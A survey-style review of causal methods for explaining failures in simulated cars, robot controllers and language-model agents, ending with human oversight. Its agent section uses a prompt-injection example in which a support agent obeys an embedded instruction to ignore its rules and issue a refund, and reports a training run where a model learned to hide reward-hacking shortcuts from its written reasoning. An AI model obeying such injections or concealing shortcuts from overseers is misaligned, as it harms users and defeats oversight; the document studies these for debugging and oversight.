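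Skipping the last step reduces the median to 207 runs for 15 obstacles and 200 removals, but leaves an explanation with 7.5 obstacles when three are enough. With the last step, the guided search found an explanation as small as the one found by exhaustive search in every case.

The guided search's saving looks larger than it is because the exhaustive search tests every combination, even after it has found a small explanation. Suppose the car has observed 11 obstacles and three of them are enough to cause the crash. A search that started with the smallest combinations and stopped at the first success would need at most 232 runs, the number of combinations with three obstacles or fewer, compared with 399 for the guided search.

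### Reproducing a crash and avoiding it

In the follow-up paper, Yaacov and colleagues argue that engineers analyse failures for two purposes. They may want to reproduce a rare crash so that they can study it, or they may want to know what would have prevented it. A sufficient explanation serves the first purpose. For the second, they define a necessary explanation, a set of obstacles that meets two conditions:

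1. If someone removes these obstacles from the original scene, the same crash no longer happens.
2. Removing only some of them is not enough.

One test adds obstacles to an empty track, and the other removes them from the actual scene. In the paper's example, the car hits obstacle 6. Obstacles 3, 5 and 6 alone reproduce the crash, so they form a sufficient explanation. But removing obstacle 3 from the original scene does not prevent the crash, because obstacles 1, 5 and 6 are also enough to cause it. Removing both 1 and 3 prevents the crash, although those two alone would not cause it.

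Yaacov and colleagues do not let their program remove the obstacle that the car hit, in this case obstacle 6. Removing it would also prevent the collision, but that answer would be uninformative.

The same difference applies to the delivery robot. If any halt counts as the same failure, the person and the closed door are each sufficient explanations, since either would halt the robot in an otherwise empty corridor. The only necessary explanation is the person and the door together, and the operator needs to know this.

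The corridor also shows a weakness in the definition. If an investigator counts only halts by the guard as failures, removing the person "avoids" the failure even though the robot still doesn't move. Similarly, a change that makes the car hit obstacle 4 instead of obstacle 6 meets the definition of a necessary explanation. An investigator who wants to reproduce a crash can reasonably count only that crash, but one who wants the car to arrive safely should count any crash as a failure.

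A sufficient explanation identifies obstacles that are enough for a crash when the others are absent, but it doesn't guarantee a crash when the others are varied. It applies to a single context, whereas even the weakest of Beckers's three kinds of sufficiency requires the outcome in every context. Yaacov and colleagues suggest keeping the sufficient obstacles in place and varying the others to generate more examples of the same crash. An engineer who does this has to rerun each new scene to see whether the car crashes, because a new obstacle might steer it away from the dangerous spot.

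The program for finding necessary explanations resembles the earlier one, with 50 random removals at the start. Yaacov and colleagues tested it on 1,500 crashes with 15 to 19 obstacles, on 12 tracks in LiteRacer and three roads in MetaDrive, a more realistic simulator. This time the exhaustive search started with the smallest sets and stopped at the first success. The guided search still needed fewer runs on average for every track and number of obstacles, but the advantage varied widely. On one wide LiteRacer track with 18 obstacles, the guided search needed 66 runs and the exhaustive search 300. On the curved MetaDrive road with 19 obstacles, they needed 324 and 340.

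### Finding a similar scene without the crash

A necessary explanation identifies which obstacles to change, but not where to move them. Yaacov and colleagues therefore used their explanations to search for counterfactual scenes, which are as similar as possible to the original but without its crash. Their program uses a third of its simulations to find necessary explanations and the rest to randomly move only the obstacles in one of them.

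They compared it with two other methods. The first, random search, moves obstacles without guidance and returns the closest scene that avoids the crash. The second is DeCaF, a method for computer-controlled machines developed in *Towards Counterfactual Explanation and Assertion Inference for CPS Debugging* (Ghazal, Yusuf and Gaaloul, 2026). DeCaF learns from earlier simulations to predict which inputs lead to failure, then uses those predictions to look for a similar input that passes.

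These are the results for two of the settings with 19 obstacles. The success rates are for 200 simulations per crash, and the distances and times for 400:

| Measure | Necessary explanations | DeCaF | Random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes avoided, short narrow winding track (LiteRacer) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Crashes avoided, straight road (MetaDrive) | 75% | 30% | 35% |
| Distance from original scene, winding track | 0.42 | 0.67 | 1.03 |
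| Distance from original scene, straight road | 0.21 | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| Minutes, winding track | 8 | 15 | 8 |
| Minutes, straight road | 7 | 8 | 7 |

With 400 simulations, random search and the new method both avoided every crash in LiteRacer. Necessary explanations gave a higher success rate in MetaDrive, where safe scenes are harder to find. The one exception with 300 simulations was the curved road with 18 obstacles, where random search succeeded in 90% of cases and the new method in 85%, a difference of one crash out of 20.

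The advantage in distance is more consistent. With 400 simulations, the new method found closer scenes than DeCaF in 74 of the 75 settings, and than random search in all 75. The comparison includes only crashes that all three methods avoided. A closer scene is more informative because an engineer cannot tell which movement prevented the crash if every obstacle has moved. The new method took about as long as random search, and DeCaF was slower than both.

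Random search did much worse than the best version of DeCaF in DeCaF's own evaluation. Ghazal and colleagues tested three simulated systems, including an automatic transmission whose engine must stay below a certain speed. They changed the values of inputs such as throttle and brake at particular times. Across 402 failing inputs, the best version found a change that prevented the failure for 82% on average, compared with 55% and 46% for the two versions that used random search.

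The two evaluations do not necessarily conflict, because they used different kinds of random search. Ghazal and colleagues used the learned model to generate random changes and then checked the selected ones in the simulator, so errors in the model could spoil the result. Yaacov and colleagues tried random changes directly in the simulator. Ghazal and colleagues call their learned model causal but acknowledge that it captures correlations between inputs and failures, so the evidence that a change prevents the failure comes from the simulator check.

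A change that makes the scene safe in the simulator may be impossible in practice. An engineer cannot remove a parked lorry from a public road, and the car will have to cope with the next one. The program can leave out obstacles that nobody can move, but it cannot propose a change to the controller. Yaacov and colleagues also assume that the obstacles stand still and that moving one does not move the others. In traffic, if one car disappears, the driver behind it will speed up. Neither paper tested whether the explanations helped engineers understand a crash better or make a better repair.

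### From the surroundings to the software

Engineers usually need to know what to change in the car. *ROCAS* (Feng, Ye and colleagues, 2024) therefore experiments first on the car's surroundings and then on its software. In the main example, a simulated car brakes suddenly in a roundabout, where another vehicle could run into it. ROCAS replays the scene with small changes to the surroundings until the car no longer brakes. Removing a red truck is enough to prevent the braking, so ROCAS identifies it as the trigger.

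The program then puts the truck back and changes the car's settings. A neural network estimates the probability that the car needs to brake, and the car brakes if the estimate exceeds 0.1. The truck looks a little like a red traffic light, so the network's estimate is about 0.2. Raising the car's speed limit makes no difference, but raising the braking threshold to 0.5 lets the car drive through. ROCAS accepts such a change only if the car behaves much as before until shortly before the accident, which rules out solutions such as keeping the car parked.

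Finding the right setting takes most of the time. Apollo, a driving system from the Chinese company Baidu, has 1,114 settings. ROCAS narrows the search by comparing the messages that pass between the software's modules in the accident and in the accident-free replay. It looks for the module that deviates first and searches only that module's settings, which excludes about 86% of all settings on average. A search of all the modules' settings found nothing in 12 hours.

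Feng and colleagues tested ROCAS on 144 simulated accidents of 12 types and found a setting responsible for the accidents in ten of the types. In the other two, either vehicles hit the car from the side or from behind, or the car had no feasible route and wandered into a kerb or bushes. Both types involved features that the software lacked and no setting could supply, and ROCAS can identify only the kinds of cause it can vary.

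A setting that prevents one accident may cause others. In another case, the car stopped for a red light meant for a different direction, and ROCAS prevented this by raising the braking threshold from 0.1 to 0.9. With that threshold, the car might drive through red lights that do apply to it. Feng and colleagues tested the new settings on 200 scenes and report that the car completed more missions than before, but these scenes were slight variations on the originals. They describe ROCAS as an aid for tuning settings, and leave people to work out why a setting mattered and how to fix it.

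Sun, Poskitt and colleagues (2024) developed ACAV to look for causes in Apollo accident recordings without changing the scene. ACAV first discards the parts of a recording unrelated to the accident. Then it uses traffic rules to pick out dangerous moments and examines what the car predicted and planned at each one. In one recording, the car overtook a vehicle near a junction because it had failed to predict the path of a second vehicle. By the time it predicted the path correctly and decided to give way, it was travelling at 39 km/h, less than 14 metres from the second vehicle.

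This kind of account is useful because it traces a collision to an earlier misjudgement. But a rule violation shortly before a crash did not necessarily cause it, so as a stricter test, Sun and colleagues planted known faults in Apollo, collected 1,206 accidents and checked whether ACAV found the right causes. It did so for 96% of the accidents from prediction faults and 86% of those from planning faults. On 110 accidents without planted faults, it identified causal events in 94%. Its most common finding, "vehicle out-of-control", came up 103 times, so it does little to distinguish one accident from another.

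Feng and colleagues describe two earlier tools for drones. MAYDAY traces a crash back through the dependencies between the drone's controllers to a suspicious block of code. RVPlayer records disturbances during a flight, such as gusts of wind, and reapplies them in a replay so that an investigator can ask what would have happened under different conditions. Neither tool transfers easily to cars, because cars have to anticipate what other road users will do and they rely on neural networks that are hard to analyse as code.

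### Repairing a controller

ROCAS can change a car's settings but not the behaviour of a neural network. In *Causal Repair of Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, Lu, Ruchkin and colleagues (2023) treat a network's behaviour as a table of inputs and outputs and ask which entries caused a failure.

Their test case is a standard problem in which a car starts in a valley and has to reach the top of the right-hand slope within 110 time steps. Its engine is too weak to drive straight up, so it must first back up the other slope to gain momentum. The car's neural network fails to reach the top in time. The repair has four steps:

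1. Divide the car's possible positions and speeds into 252 cells, and its possible engine commands into 20 levels. The network's behaviour becomes a table with one level per cell.
2. Check that a car following the table still fails, so that the table is a fair stand-in for the network.
3. Try random tables until one gets the car to the top in time.
4. Move the entries of the successful table back towards the original ones, step by step, and undo any step that makes the car fail again.

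The entries that still differ at the end form an actual cause under the Halpern-Pearl definition, and their new values are the repair. In the case that Lu and colleagues describe in most detail, 153 of the 252 entries still differed. The repaired car reached the top, but a cause that includes three-fifths of the controller's behaviour gives an engineer little idea of what went wrong. Two other successful tables led to two more repairs, so the 153 entries are only one of several answers. The fourth step took about two and a half hours, or 83 minutes with a faster way of choosing the steps, and nearly all of that time was spent running the simulator.

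If the third step finds no successful table, the fault may lie outside the controller. After 3,838 failures in a row, an investigator can be 95% confident that at most one in 1,000 possible tables would work. This is limited evidence that the controller is not at fault because, as Lu and colleagues note, there are so many possible tables that even one in a million is a huge number.

The main weakness is that the repair covers a single starting position. The new entries could make the car fail from positions where it previously succeeded. Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) try to limit such side effects in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*. They also observe that blocking an action just before an accident may be too late, because the dangerous action may have come many steps earlier. A car going too fast to stop, for example, should have braked sooner.

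ReachECO, a method by Kresse and colleagues, analyses which states the controller could reach over several steps. If the analysis fails to show that the controller is safe, ReachECO uses the result to determine which actions to forbid and where. For one type of controller, which engineers can convert into a digital circuit, the repair leaves behaviour unchanged outside the targeted cells. Kresse and colleagues prove that the procedure is sound and always finishes, and they used it to repair unsafe controllers for three simulated tasks. This result is stronger than a successful rerun of one failure, but it requires a mathematical model of how the vehicle moves.

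### Learning from many failures

All these methods start from a particular failure. *Why did I fail?* (Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro, 2022) had earlier given robots a general model of what makes a task fail. Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro simulated a robot stacking one cube on another 20,000 times, with random positions, drop heights and colours. They used the results to learn a causal Bayesian network, a graph of which variables affect which, with the probability of each effect. The network showed that position and drop height affect success and that colour does not.

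When a robot drops a cube badly, the program looks for the smallest change that would have raised the predicted chance of success above 80%. One explanation was that the robot had stacked the upper cube too high and too far to the front of the lower one. The choice of cause can be arbitrary. In another case, the cube was slightly too high and slightly off centre, and correcting either error would have been enough. The program gave height as the cause only because its search tried that change first.

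In that second case, the predicted chance of success was already 58% before any correction, so the height may have made failure more likely without causing this cube to fall. The explanation applies a general tendency to a single event. Elimelech and colleagues avoid this problem by rerunning the event, which works only because their simulator gives the same result every time.

Unlike the studies of cars, this one used real robots. Two robots each made 180 attempts to stack cubes, and one of them also dropped a ball into containers. By the researchers' measure, the probabilities learned in simulation agreed with the real results by 70% for the cubes and 72% for the ball. The largest differences for the cubes came from high drops, which failed more often in reality than in simulation. The researchers had to use their own knowledge to set the direction of four arrows in the graph for the ball,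 because the data showed only that the variables were linked.

A follow-up, *A Causal-based Approach to Explain, Predict and Prevent Failures in Robotic Tasks* (2022), uses the learned model to predict failures before the robot acts. If the model predicts one, the robot looks for a correction. The model can also take earlier actions into account. For example, a tower of four cubes may collapse because of a cube the robot placed several actions earlier. A method that reruns a past crash can't give such a warning, which is a good reason to learn general tendencies as well.

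### Real accidents

The studies of vehicle crashes all used simulated accidents. Feng and colleagues explain that companies generally treat data on real accidents as proprietary and that experiments with real vehicles are expensive. Manufacturers are therefore best placed, for now, to apply these methods to real accidents, because they have the recordings, the software and the simulators.

Such an analysis could help explain Waymo's freeway incidents. The June recall left open whether a car that entered a closed construction zone had missed the signs or given too much weight to other hazards. An engineer could replay one of these incidents without the other hazards. If the car then stayed out of the zone, the hazards made a difference. If it still drove in, they were not needed for the failure, and a missed sign would be a more likely cause.

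Removing the signs and cones would not help, because there would then be no closure for the car to respect. The methods of Elimelech, Yaacov and their colleagues identify objects whose presence leads to a crash, so they are poorly suited to a car that fails to respond to an object. The engineer could instead make the signs larger or brighter and see whether the car responds. But this would work only if the simulator reproduces what the car's sensors received on the road. If the car missed a sign because of glare and the simulator shows the sign clearly, the car will respond correctly in the replay and the engineer will not find the fault.

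## Can causal methods find the step that made a language-model agent fail?

Rerunning a simulated crash from the same scene reliably produces the same crash, but a language-model agent can fail at a task on one attempt and succeed on the next even though nobody has changed anything. This happens because a language model usually picks each word partly at random from the likely options.

Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, describes an agent's run as a sequence of steps. At each step, the agent has its instructions, a description of its tools and all the messages so far. It chooses an action, such as writing a message or calling a tool, and receives a result. In Shah's example, a customer-support agent receives a message with an embedded instruction to ignore its rules and give a full refund. The agent then takes four steps:

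1. It looks up the order.
2. It decides to give a refund.
3. It calls the refund tool.
4. It writes a polite confirmation.

The third step does the damage, but it only carries out the decision from the second.

Researchers call the search for the responsible step failure attribution. The usual definition applies the but-for test to each step and picks the earliest one that passes:

t* = min { t : correcting step t would have made the run succeed }

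### Finding the step from the log

The standard benchmark for this task, Who&When, dates from 2025. According to *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), it contains logs of 184 failed runs. In each run, several agents, each a language model with a different role, worked together on a task. Software assembled the teams for 126 of the runs, which average 9 steps, and people designed the team for the other 58, which average 29. Human experts labelled the responsible agent and the decisive step in each log.

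The best step accuracy in the original study was about 14%, according to *CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) and Shah. Results have since improved a good deal. The first five rows below come from Wang and colleagues, and the last three from *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026). All figures are percentages of runs.

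| Method | Right agent, short runs | Right step, short runs | Right agent, long runs | Right step, long runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29.1 | 19.1 | 12.0 | 4.2 |
| Model reads the whole log at once | 61.1 | 13.5 | 50.0 | 5.2 |
| Model judges one step at a time | 39.7 | 27.4 | 36.0 | 6.6 |
| Statistics from repeated reruns (FAMAS) | 55.6 | 23.8 | 62.1 | 41.4 |
| Causal graph built from the log (CHIEF) | 76.8 | 52.0 | 77.6 | 29.3 |
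| GPT-5.6 Terra, asked directly | 65.1 | 52.4 | 67.9 | 35.7 |
| Opus 4.8, asked directly | 61.9 | 46.0 | 78.6 | 39.3 |
| Opus 5, asked directly | 66.7 | 50.8 | 82.1 | 35.7 |

On short runs, a model that read the whole log at once was worse than random guessing at finding the step that caused the failure. The best recent methods find that step about half the time on short runs and two times in five on long ones.

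Small differences between the recent methods mean little. Zheng and colleagues tested on only 63 short and 28 long runs, so Opus 4.8's 39.3% on the long runs is 11 of 28. Wang and colleagues gave the methods in their rows the correct answer to the task, which an overseer may not have. Without the answer, CHIEF's step accuracy on short runs falls from 52.0% to 45.6%.

A method that misses the exact step could still help an engineer by pointing close to it. *FALAT* (2026), which searches the log by following dependencies between steps, finds the exact step in up to 29.1% of long runs and comes within five steps of it in up to 53.4%. But a window of five steps on either side covers 11 steps, more than a third of an average long run.

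Some of the apparent errors may come from the labels. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts independently marked every step that contributed to failure in 289 logs, and they differed in up to about 60% of cases. For example, one expert may blame an agent for writing code instead of searching the web first, while another considers either approach acceptable. The paper concludes that earlier benchmarks made models look worse than they are, because a reasonable answer counts as wrong if it differs from the single label.

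Researchers can avoid disputed labels by planting the error themselves. *Who&When Pro* contains 12,326 failures, each made by exactly replaying the start of a successful run and then inserting a mistake. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) leaves out the benchmark's single-agent runs because attribution scores on them are already near the maximum. Those scores are encouraging, but a planted mistake in an otherwise successful run is probably easier to spot than the cause of a natural failure with several questionable steps.

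### A causal graph without reruns

CHIEF, the method that Wang and colleagues developed, uses a language model to turn the log into a graph before looking for the error:

1. The model divides the run into subtasks and records what each agent observed, thought, did and got back. It links subtasks, agents and steps that depend on one another.
2. It writes a goal and acceptance criteria for each subtask. Working backwards from the end, it looks for subtasks that missed their goal, then for the agents and steps at fault.
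3. It discards steps that only passed on an earlier error, and errors that the agents later corrected.

In one of the paper's examples, the task sets a limit of a five-minute walk. A coordinating agent notes the limit at step 14, but a web-browsing agent overlooks it at step 16, and the failure becomes visible at step 19. CHIEF must trace the failure back and determine which of the two agents was responsible.

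The graph is of little use by itself. With only the first stage, the model identified the right step in 24.6% of short runs, compared with 52.0% with the full method. On long runs, it identified the right agent less often than a model given only the log (37.9% compared with 50.0%).

CHIEF, which builds a graph, uses about 55,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per long log. FAMAS uses about 432,000 because it reruns each task many times to look for steps that tend to accompany failure. FAMAS has the highest step accuracy on long runs, even though it changes nothing in the runs and so finds correlations rather than causes.

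In CHIEF's last stage, which Wang and colleagues call "counterfactual attribution", the model reads the log and predicts what would have happened, without any counterfactual run. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the diagnosis can go wrong if the model wrongly links two steps.

An error in the log of a failed run may have had nothing to do with the failure. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, cite an earlier study of 14 types of failure, which found that agents often neglect to check their work in successful runs too. They give another example from their analysis of ActBench, a collection of test attacks on agents compiled by other researchers. Replies from outside services carried 84.9% of the successful attacks, but they also carried the attack in 84.6% of all tasks, so the high share doesn't show that such replies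 are especially dangerous. After adjusting for other differences, they found no clear effect of the route in either direction.

### Replacing a step

Bonagiri and colleagues test steps by changing them. Their program, CausalFlow, borrows the idea of intervention from the Halpern-Pearl definition and works through a failed run as follows:

1. For each step except the last, a language model sees the step, what came before it and how the run failed, and proposes three small corrections.
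2. The program puts each correction in place of the original step, leaves the earlier steps alone and runs the later ones again.
3. The step scores 1 if at least one correction rescues the run, and 0 otherwise.
4. If several corrections work, the program keeps the one that changes the fewest words.

The tests covered four sets of tasks. The table compares the method with Self-Refine and Self-Reflection, which have a model criticise its answer and write a new one.

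| Task | Failed runs | Repaired by CausalFlow | Repaired by the better rival | How CausalFlow checked the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 330 | 52.4% | 21.3% | A model predicted it |
| Short Python programs | 488 | 41.2% | 80.3% | By running the program |
| Hard questions needing web search | 146 | 21.9% | 17.3% | A model predicted it |
| Medical questions needing web search | 335 | 44.5% | 6.7% | A model predicted it |

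In total, CausalFlow repaired 555 of 1,299 failures, or 42.7%. The count for Python programs is unreliable, since the reported passes and failures add up to more than the number of tasks. The four experiments took 21 hours and cost about $85 in language-model fees, including the original runs. That is roughly 15 cents per repair overall, but 51 cents for the hard web questions. Further tests brought the total cost to about $130.

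CausalFlow executed the repaired work only in the Python tasks, where a rival method repaired nearly twice as many failures as it did. In the other tasks, a language model judged whether the changed run would have succeeded. Bonagiri and colleagues checked some of these judgements by hand and found that, among the clear cases, 20 of 22 were right for the hard web questions and 25 of 29 for the medical questions. CausalFlow also had an advantage over its rivals because its prompt for writing repairs included the correct answer, with an instruction not to use it directly.

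The agent has to record its steps in a fixed format so that they can be tested, and this alone made it worse at mathematics. It solved 75.0% of the problems, while a model that answered freely solved 88.1%. The repairs raised the agent's score to the same 88.1%, so the format may have caused many of the failures that were repaired.

CausalFlow's high repair rates do not establish that it finds the right step, because nobody compared its choices with known causes. The paper does report a "precision" of 68% to 84%, defined as the share of steps scoring 1 for which some correction rescues the run. By the score's definition, this should be 100%. The shortfall may be because some rescues did not happen again on a second check.

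### Redrawing a step

Shah's program, Causal Agent Replay, asks what would have happened if the same agent had taken the step again. It keeps all the earlier steps, has the agent choose the action at one step afresh, and lets it continue to the end. After many repetitions, the effect of the step is the fall in the failure rate:

effect of step k = 1 − P(failure, if the agent chooses again from step k onwards)

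The 1 is there because the actual run failed. Shah reports each effect with a confidence interval because estimates from only a few reruns can be misleading.

Choosing again at one step also means choosing again at all the later ones. Suppose an agent's third step decides whether it succeeds, and the agent gets that step wrong 40% of the time. Restarting from the first, second or third step then gives a failure rate of 40%, so all three have an effect of 0.6, even if the first two are irrelevant. Restarting from the fourth step has no effect, because the mistake has already happened. Shah therefore picks the latest step whose effect is clearly above zero, in this case the third, and calls it the point of commitment. In the refund run, it would be the decision to give the refund, if the agent would sometimes have decided otherwise.

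The method fails if the embedded instruction fools the agent every time, because the agent will make the same decision however often it chooses again, and the measured effect of that step will be zero. For such cases the program can also force a different action, replace a tool's result, edit the message history or swap the language model. Deleting the embedded instruction and rerunning the agent would show whether the instruction was needed for the refund. *AgenTracer (2025)* also avoids the problem, by replacing actions with better ones supplied by an outside guide. The paper uses this method to label more than 2,000 failures and train a small model to find decisive errors.

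Shah tested the program only on small artificial models with known causes. It found the decisive step in those models, but Shah gives no cost figures. The number of reruns can grow quickly, since 20 continuations from each step of a 29-step run would come to 580. Reruns also need simulated tools, because an investigator can't issue a real refund 20 times.

### Two errors at once

Shah uses Shapley values to divide the blame among steps that matter only in combination. In one of the artificial models, a run fails only if two steps both go wrong. The published figures imply that each step goes wrong 30% of the time when the agent chooses again.

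If neither step keeps its original error, the chance of failure is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. If one keeps its error, the chance is 0.3, and if both do, it is 1. Keeping the first step's error therefore raises the chance of failure by 0.21 if the second step doesn't keep its error, and by 0.7 if it does. The average of these two increases, 0.455, is the first step's Shapley value, and by symmetry the second step has the same value. The two values add up to the whole rise from 0.09 to 1. Shah's program estimated them as 0.44 and 0.45, and gave about 0 for a third, irrelevant step.

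The table compares this case with an invented one in which either error alone is enough to make the run fail. It assumes that CausalFlow proposes a perfect correction for each step it tests.

| Measure | Failure needs both errors | Either error is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of choosing again from step 1 | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Effect of choosing again from step 2 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Point of commitment | Step 2 | Step 1 |
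| Steps that CausalFlow scores 1 | Both | Almost always step 1 only |
| Shapley value of each step | 0.455 | 0.245 |

In the "either" case, CausalFlow can make the run succeed by correcting step 1, because the agent then repeats step 2 and gets it right 70% of the time. Over three attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.3³, or about 97%. Correcting step 2 never helps, because the error at step 1 remains. CausalFlow would therefore report only step 1 to an engineer, although the error at step 2 would have made the run fail by itself.

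The usual definition of failure attribution is also difficult to apply here, because the result depends on whether the later steps run again after a correction. If they do, step 1 is probably the decisive error. If they stay as they were, no single correction would have rescued the run, so there is no decisive error. When both errors are necessary for the failure, the decisive error is the first step under this definition and the second under Shah's rule.

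Shapley values treat the two steps equally in both cases, but they require testing combinations that may make little sense. For example, the program may keep an agent's original second action after a different first one, even if the second action refers to a file that the new run never opened. The number of combinations also grows exponentially with the number of steps, so Shah's program tests a random sample of them.

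Sometimes the cause is spread over many steps. Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe an experiment by Liu and colleagues on agents that repeatedly chose whether to cooperate with one another. Replacing most of an 80-round history with invented cooperative rounds raised one model's rate of cooperation from 6.9% to 97.4%. A method that changes one round at a time might not have detected this effect.

### Does a successful repair identify the cause?

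Even when a run contains only one error, a repair can succeed by luck. Suppose a step is irrelevant, but the agent succeeds in 20% of reruns from that point. If CausalFlow tries three "corrections" of the step, the chance that at least one run succeeds is 1 − 0.8³, or 49%, so it would give the irrelevant step a score of 1 about half the time. When Bonagiri and colleagues ran CausalFlow three times on the same 12 failed mathematics runs, it repaired seven, eight and six of them.

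The remedy is to rerun the agent as many times without the correction as with it. If it succeeds in 12 of 20 corrected runs and 4 of 20 uncorrected ones, the correction probably helped. Shah's method of choosing again provides this comparison, so the two methods would work better together than alone.

Reruns must also start from the situation the agent was in. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a simulated task whose tools sometimes failed at random, then continued from each one using a fixed program instead of a language model. The restored copies always matched one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states did not include the position in the computer's sequence of random numbers. When the researchers restored that too, every copy matched the original run.

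The mismatch did not change the final result in any of the 24 cases, but nobody has measured how much it matters for language models. Pakhomov and Nijkamp found that no existing rerunning method, including CausalFlow and Causal Agent Replay, reports how closely its restored runs match the originals. They want researchers to publish that figure with any claim about what caused a failure.

Correcting a step may reliably rescue a run even if that step didn't cause the failure. If an agent misreads a price and then adds up a bill, correcting the total works as surely as correcting the price. Bonagiri and colleagues write that only one or two steps scored 1 in most of the runs they repaired. But in a separate test on 100 failed mathematics runs, with five proposed corrections for each step, at least two corrections succeeded at 615 steps, or about six per run. The agent is unlikely to have made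 six independent mistakes in each run, so most of these steps were probably just places where the answer could still be saved.

Knowing the correct answer makes it easier to rescue a run at a late step. In a test of 21 runs on hard web questions, removing the answer from the repair prompt lowered the success rate of proposed repairs from 62.6% to 41.4%. The rate fell from 64.7% to 58.7% for medical questions and did not fall for mathematics or programs. Some of the web repairs may therefore have worked because they added information the agent could not have known at that step.

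Choosing the earliest successful repair does not solve the problem, because improving a step that had nothing wrong with it can also prevent the failure. In the refund run, replacing the order lookup with a check for suspicious instructions might prevent the refund, but looking up the order was not a mistake.

If a repair succeeds more often than rerunning the agent without it, it identifies a point at which a change would have prevented the failure, which helps someone adding a safeguard. To call the original step a mistake, an investigator also needs a standard for what the agent should have done with the information it had. Experts in the study by In and colleagues disagreed about that standard, and more reruns would not settle their disagreement.

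A method can also combine reading the log with rerunning the agent. *DoVer* (2025) has a model pick a suspected step from the log, then tests that suspicion by editing the plan or message at that point and resuming the run. This takes far fewer reruns than testing every step, but it can miss the cause if nothing in the log makes the right step look suspicious.

### Why not ask the agent?

Asking the agent why it gave the refund would take much less work, but the answer may not reflect what determined the decision, because the language model writes it afterwards from the log. AXIS, which explains the decisions of driverless cars, at least has its language model query a simulator before answering.

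A model may also be a poor critic of its own work. Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe an experiment by Chen and colleagues, who showed models the same wrong claim, word for word, either as their own earlier thought or as coming from a user, a tool or memory. Models explicitly corrected the claim 23 to 93 percentage points more often when it seemed to come from elsewhere.

Zheng and colleagues found that a model's answer can also leave out information the model holds internally. They trained a simple classifier to find the decisive step from small models' internal activity while the models read failure logs. With a seven-billion-parameter version of Qwen, the classifier was right for 47.6% of short runs, while the model's written answers were right for 14.3% at best. Because the classifier was trained on labelled examples, it may partly have learned where in a run mistakes tend to occur.

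Many models write out their reasoning before they act, which looks like better evidence than an explanation given afterwards. Developers can damage that evidence during training. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut here means getting a high score without doing the task as intended. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results:

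- Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning.
- Signs of shortcuts in the solutions themselves became 26% more frequent.
- The share of shortcuts that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the signs in the solutions are a fair measure of the number of shortcuts, there were about 126 shortcuts at the end for every 100 at the start, and the number not mentioned rose from 11 to 46. In a comparable run where the training process could no longer see the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the change.

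An overseer who read only the reasoning would have thought the model was improving. The result comes from one small run, so it does not give a general rate of unfaithful reasoning. But even before the penalty had taken effect, the model left about one in nine shortcuts out of its reasoning.

Models also differ in how well they can control what they write while reasoning. According to Cheng, Gemini 3.1 Pro is better at this than any current model, but nobody knew that when the model came out because the benchmark for measuring this control did not yet exist. A model with more control could more easily leave something out of its written reasoning, but having that control is not evidence that it does.

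An agent's written reasoning can still suggest what to test. Suppose the support agent wrote that it gave the refund because the order had arrived damaged. An engineer can delete the customer's complaint about damage, leave the embedded instruction in place and run the agent 20 times from that point. The engineer can then restore the complaint, delete the instruction and run the agent another 20 times. If the agent keeps giving refunds in the first set of runs and stops in the second, the damage was not the reason for the refund.

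## Do causal explanations help people oversee an agent?

Suppose an engineer's reruns show that a hidden instruction, rather than the damaged goods, led a support agent to give a refund. The engineer can tell this to the manager who approves refunds. An experiment with people is needed to find out whether the manager then blocks more bad refunds, because that depends on the manager as well as the explanation.

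Experiments on explanations measure four outcomes, which are easy to confuse:

- Liking: people find the explanation satisfying, or trust the agent more.
- Understanding: they can answer questions about how the agent works or what happened.
- Prediction: they can tell what the agent will do in a new situation.
- Intervention: they correct or stop the agent when they should, and otherwise leave it alone.

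The operator in the corridor could like the message "person in path", understand the guard and correctly predict when it will fire, yet still wait in vain for the robot to move because nobody mentioned the door. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) similarly warns that, when a program advises people, testing whether they can guess its output can be a misleading guide to how well they will decide with its help.

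### What an overseer needs

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. They argue that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if they meet four conditions:

| Condition | What it means | What an explanation can add |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | The person can make a real difference to the system or its effects | Nothing, unless it points out a control the person had overlooked |
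| Epistemic access | The person knows enough about the situation and the available actions | A good deal |
| Self-control | The person can decide on an action and carry it out | Little, and a long message may distract them |
| Fitting intentions | The person wants to reduce the risk | Little |

The last column goes slightly beyond Sterz and colleagues, who claim only that explanations, what-if tools and log files improve epistemic access. Explanations can't make up for a broken stop button, or for a job so dull that the person watching a fleet of vehicles can't concentrate.

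Epistemic access includes knowing what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which controls exist and what each would do. The explanation "A person triggered the guard" covers only what the system is doing. To choose an action, the operator also needs to know what the robot will do once the person has moved.

The conditions can affect one another. In a drone-oversight experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the drone's crash. Time pressure can reduce both knowledge and power, because an overseer with a few seconds to respond may not understand the warning or reach the controls. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) suggests that designing more motivating and satisfying work could make fitting intentions more likely.

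Sterz and colleagues reached their four conditions by argument, not experiment, and they leave open how much of each is enough. Their account still helps us interpret the experiments, because a study in which participants can't control the agent provides evidence about epistemic access at most.

### Predicting a program's decisions

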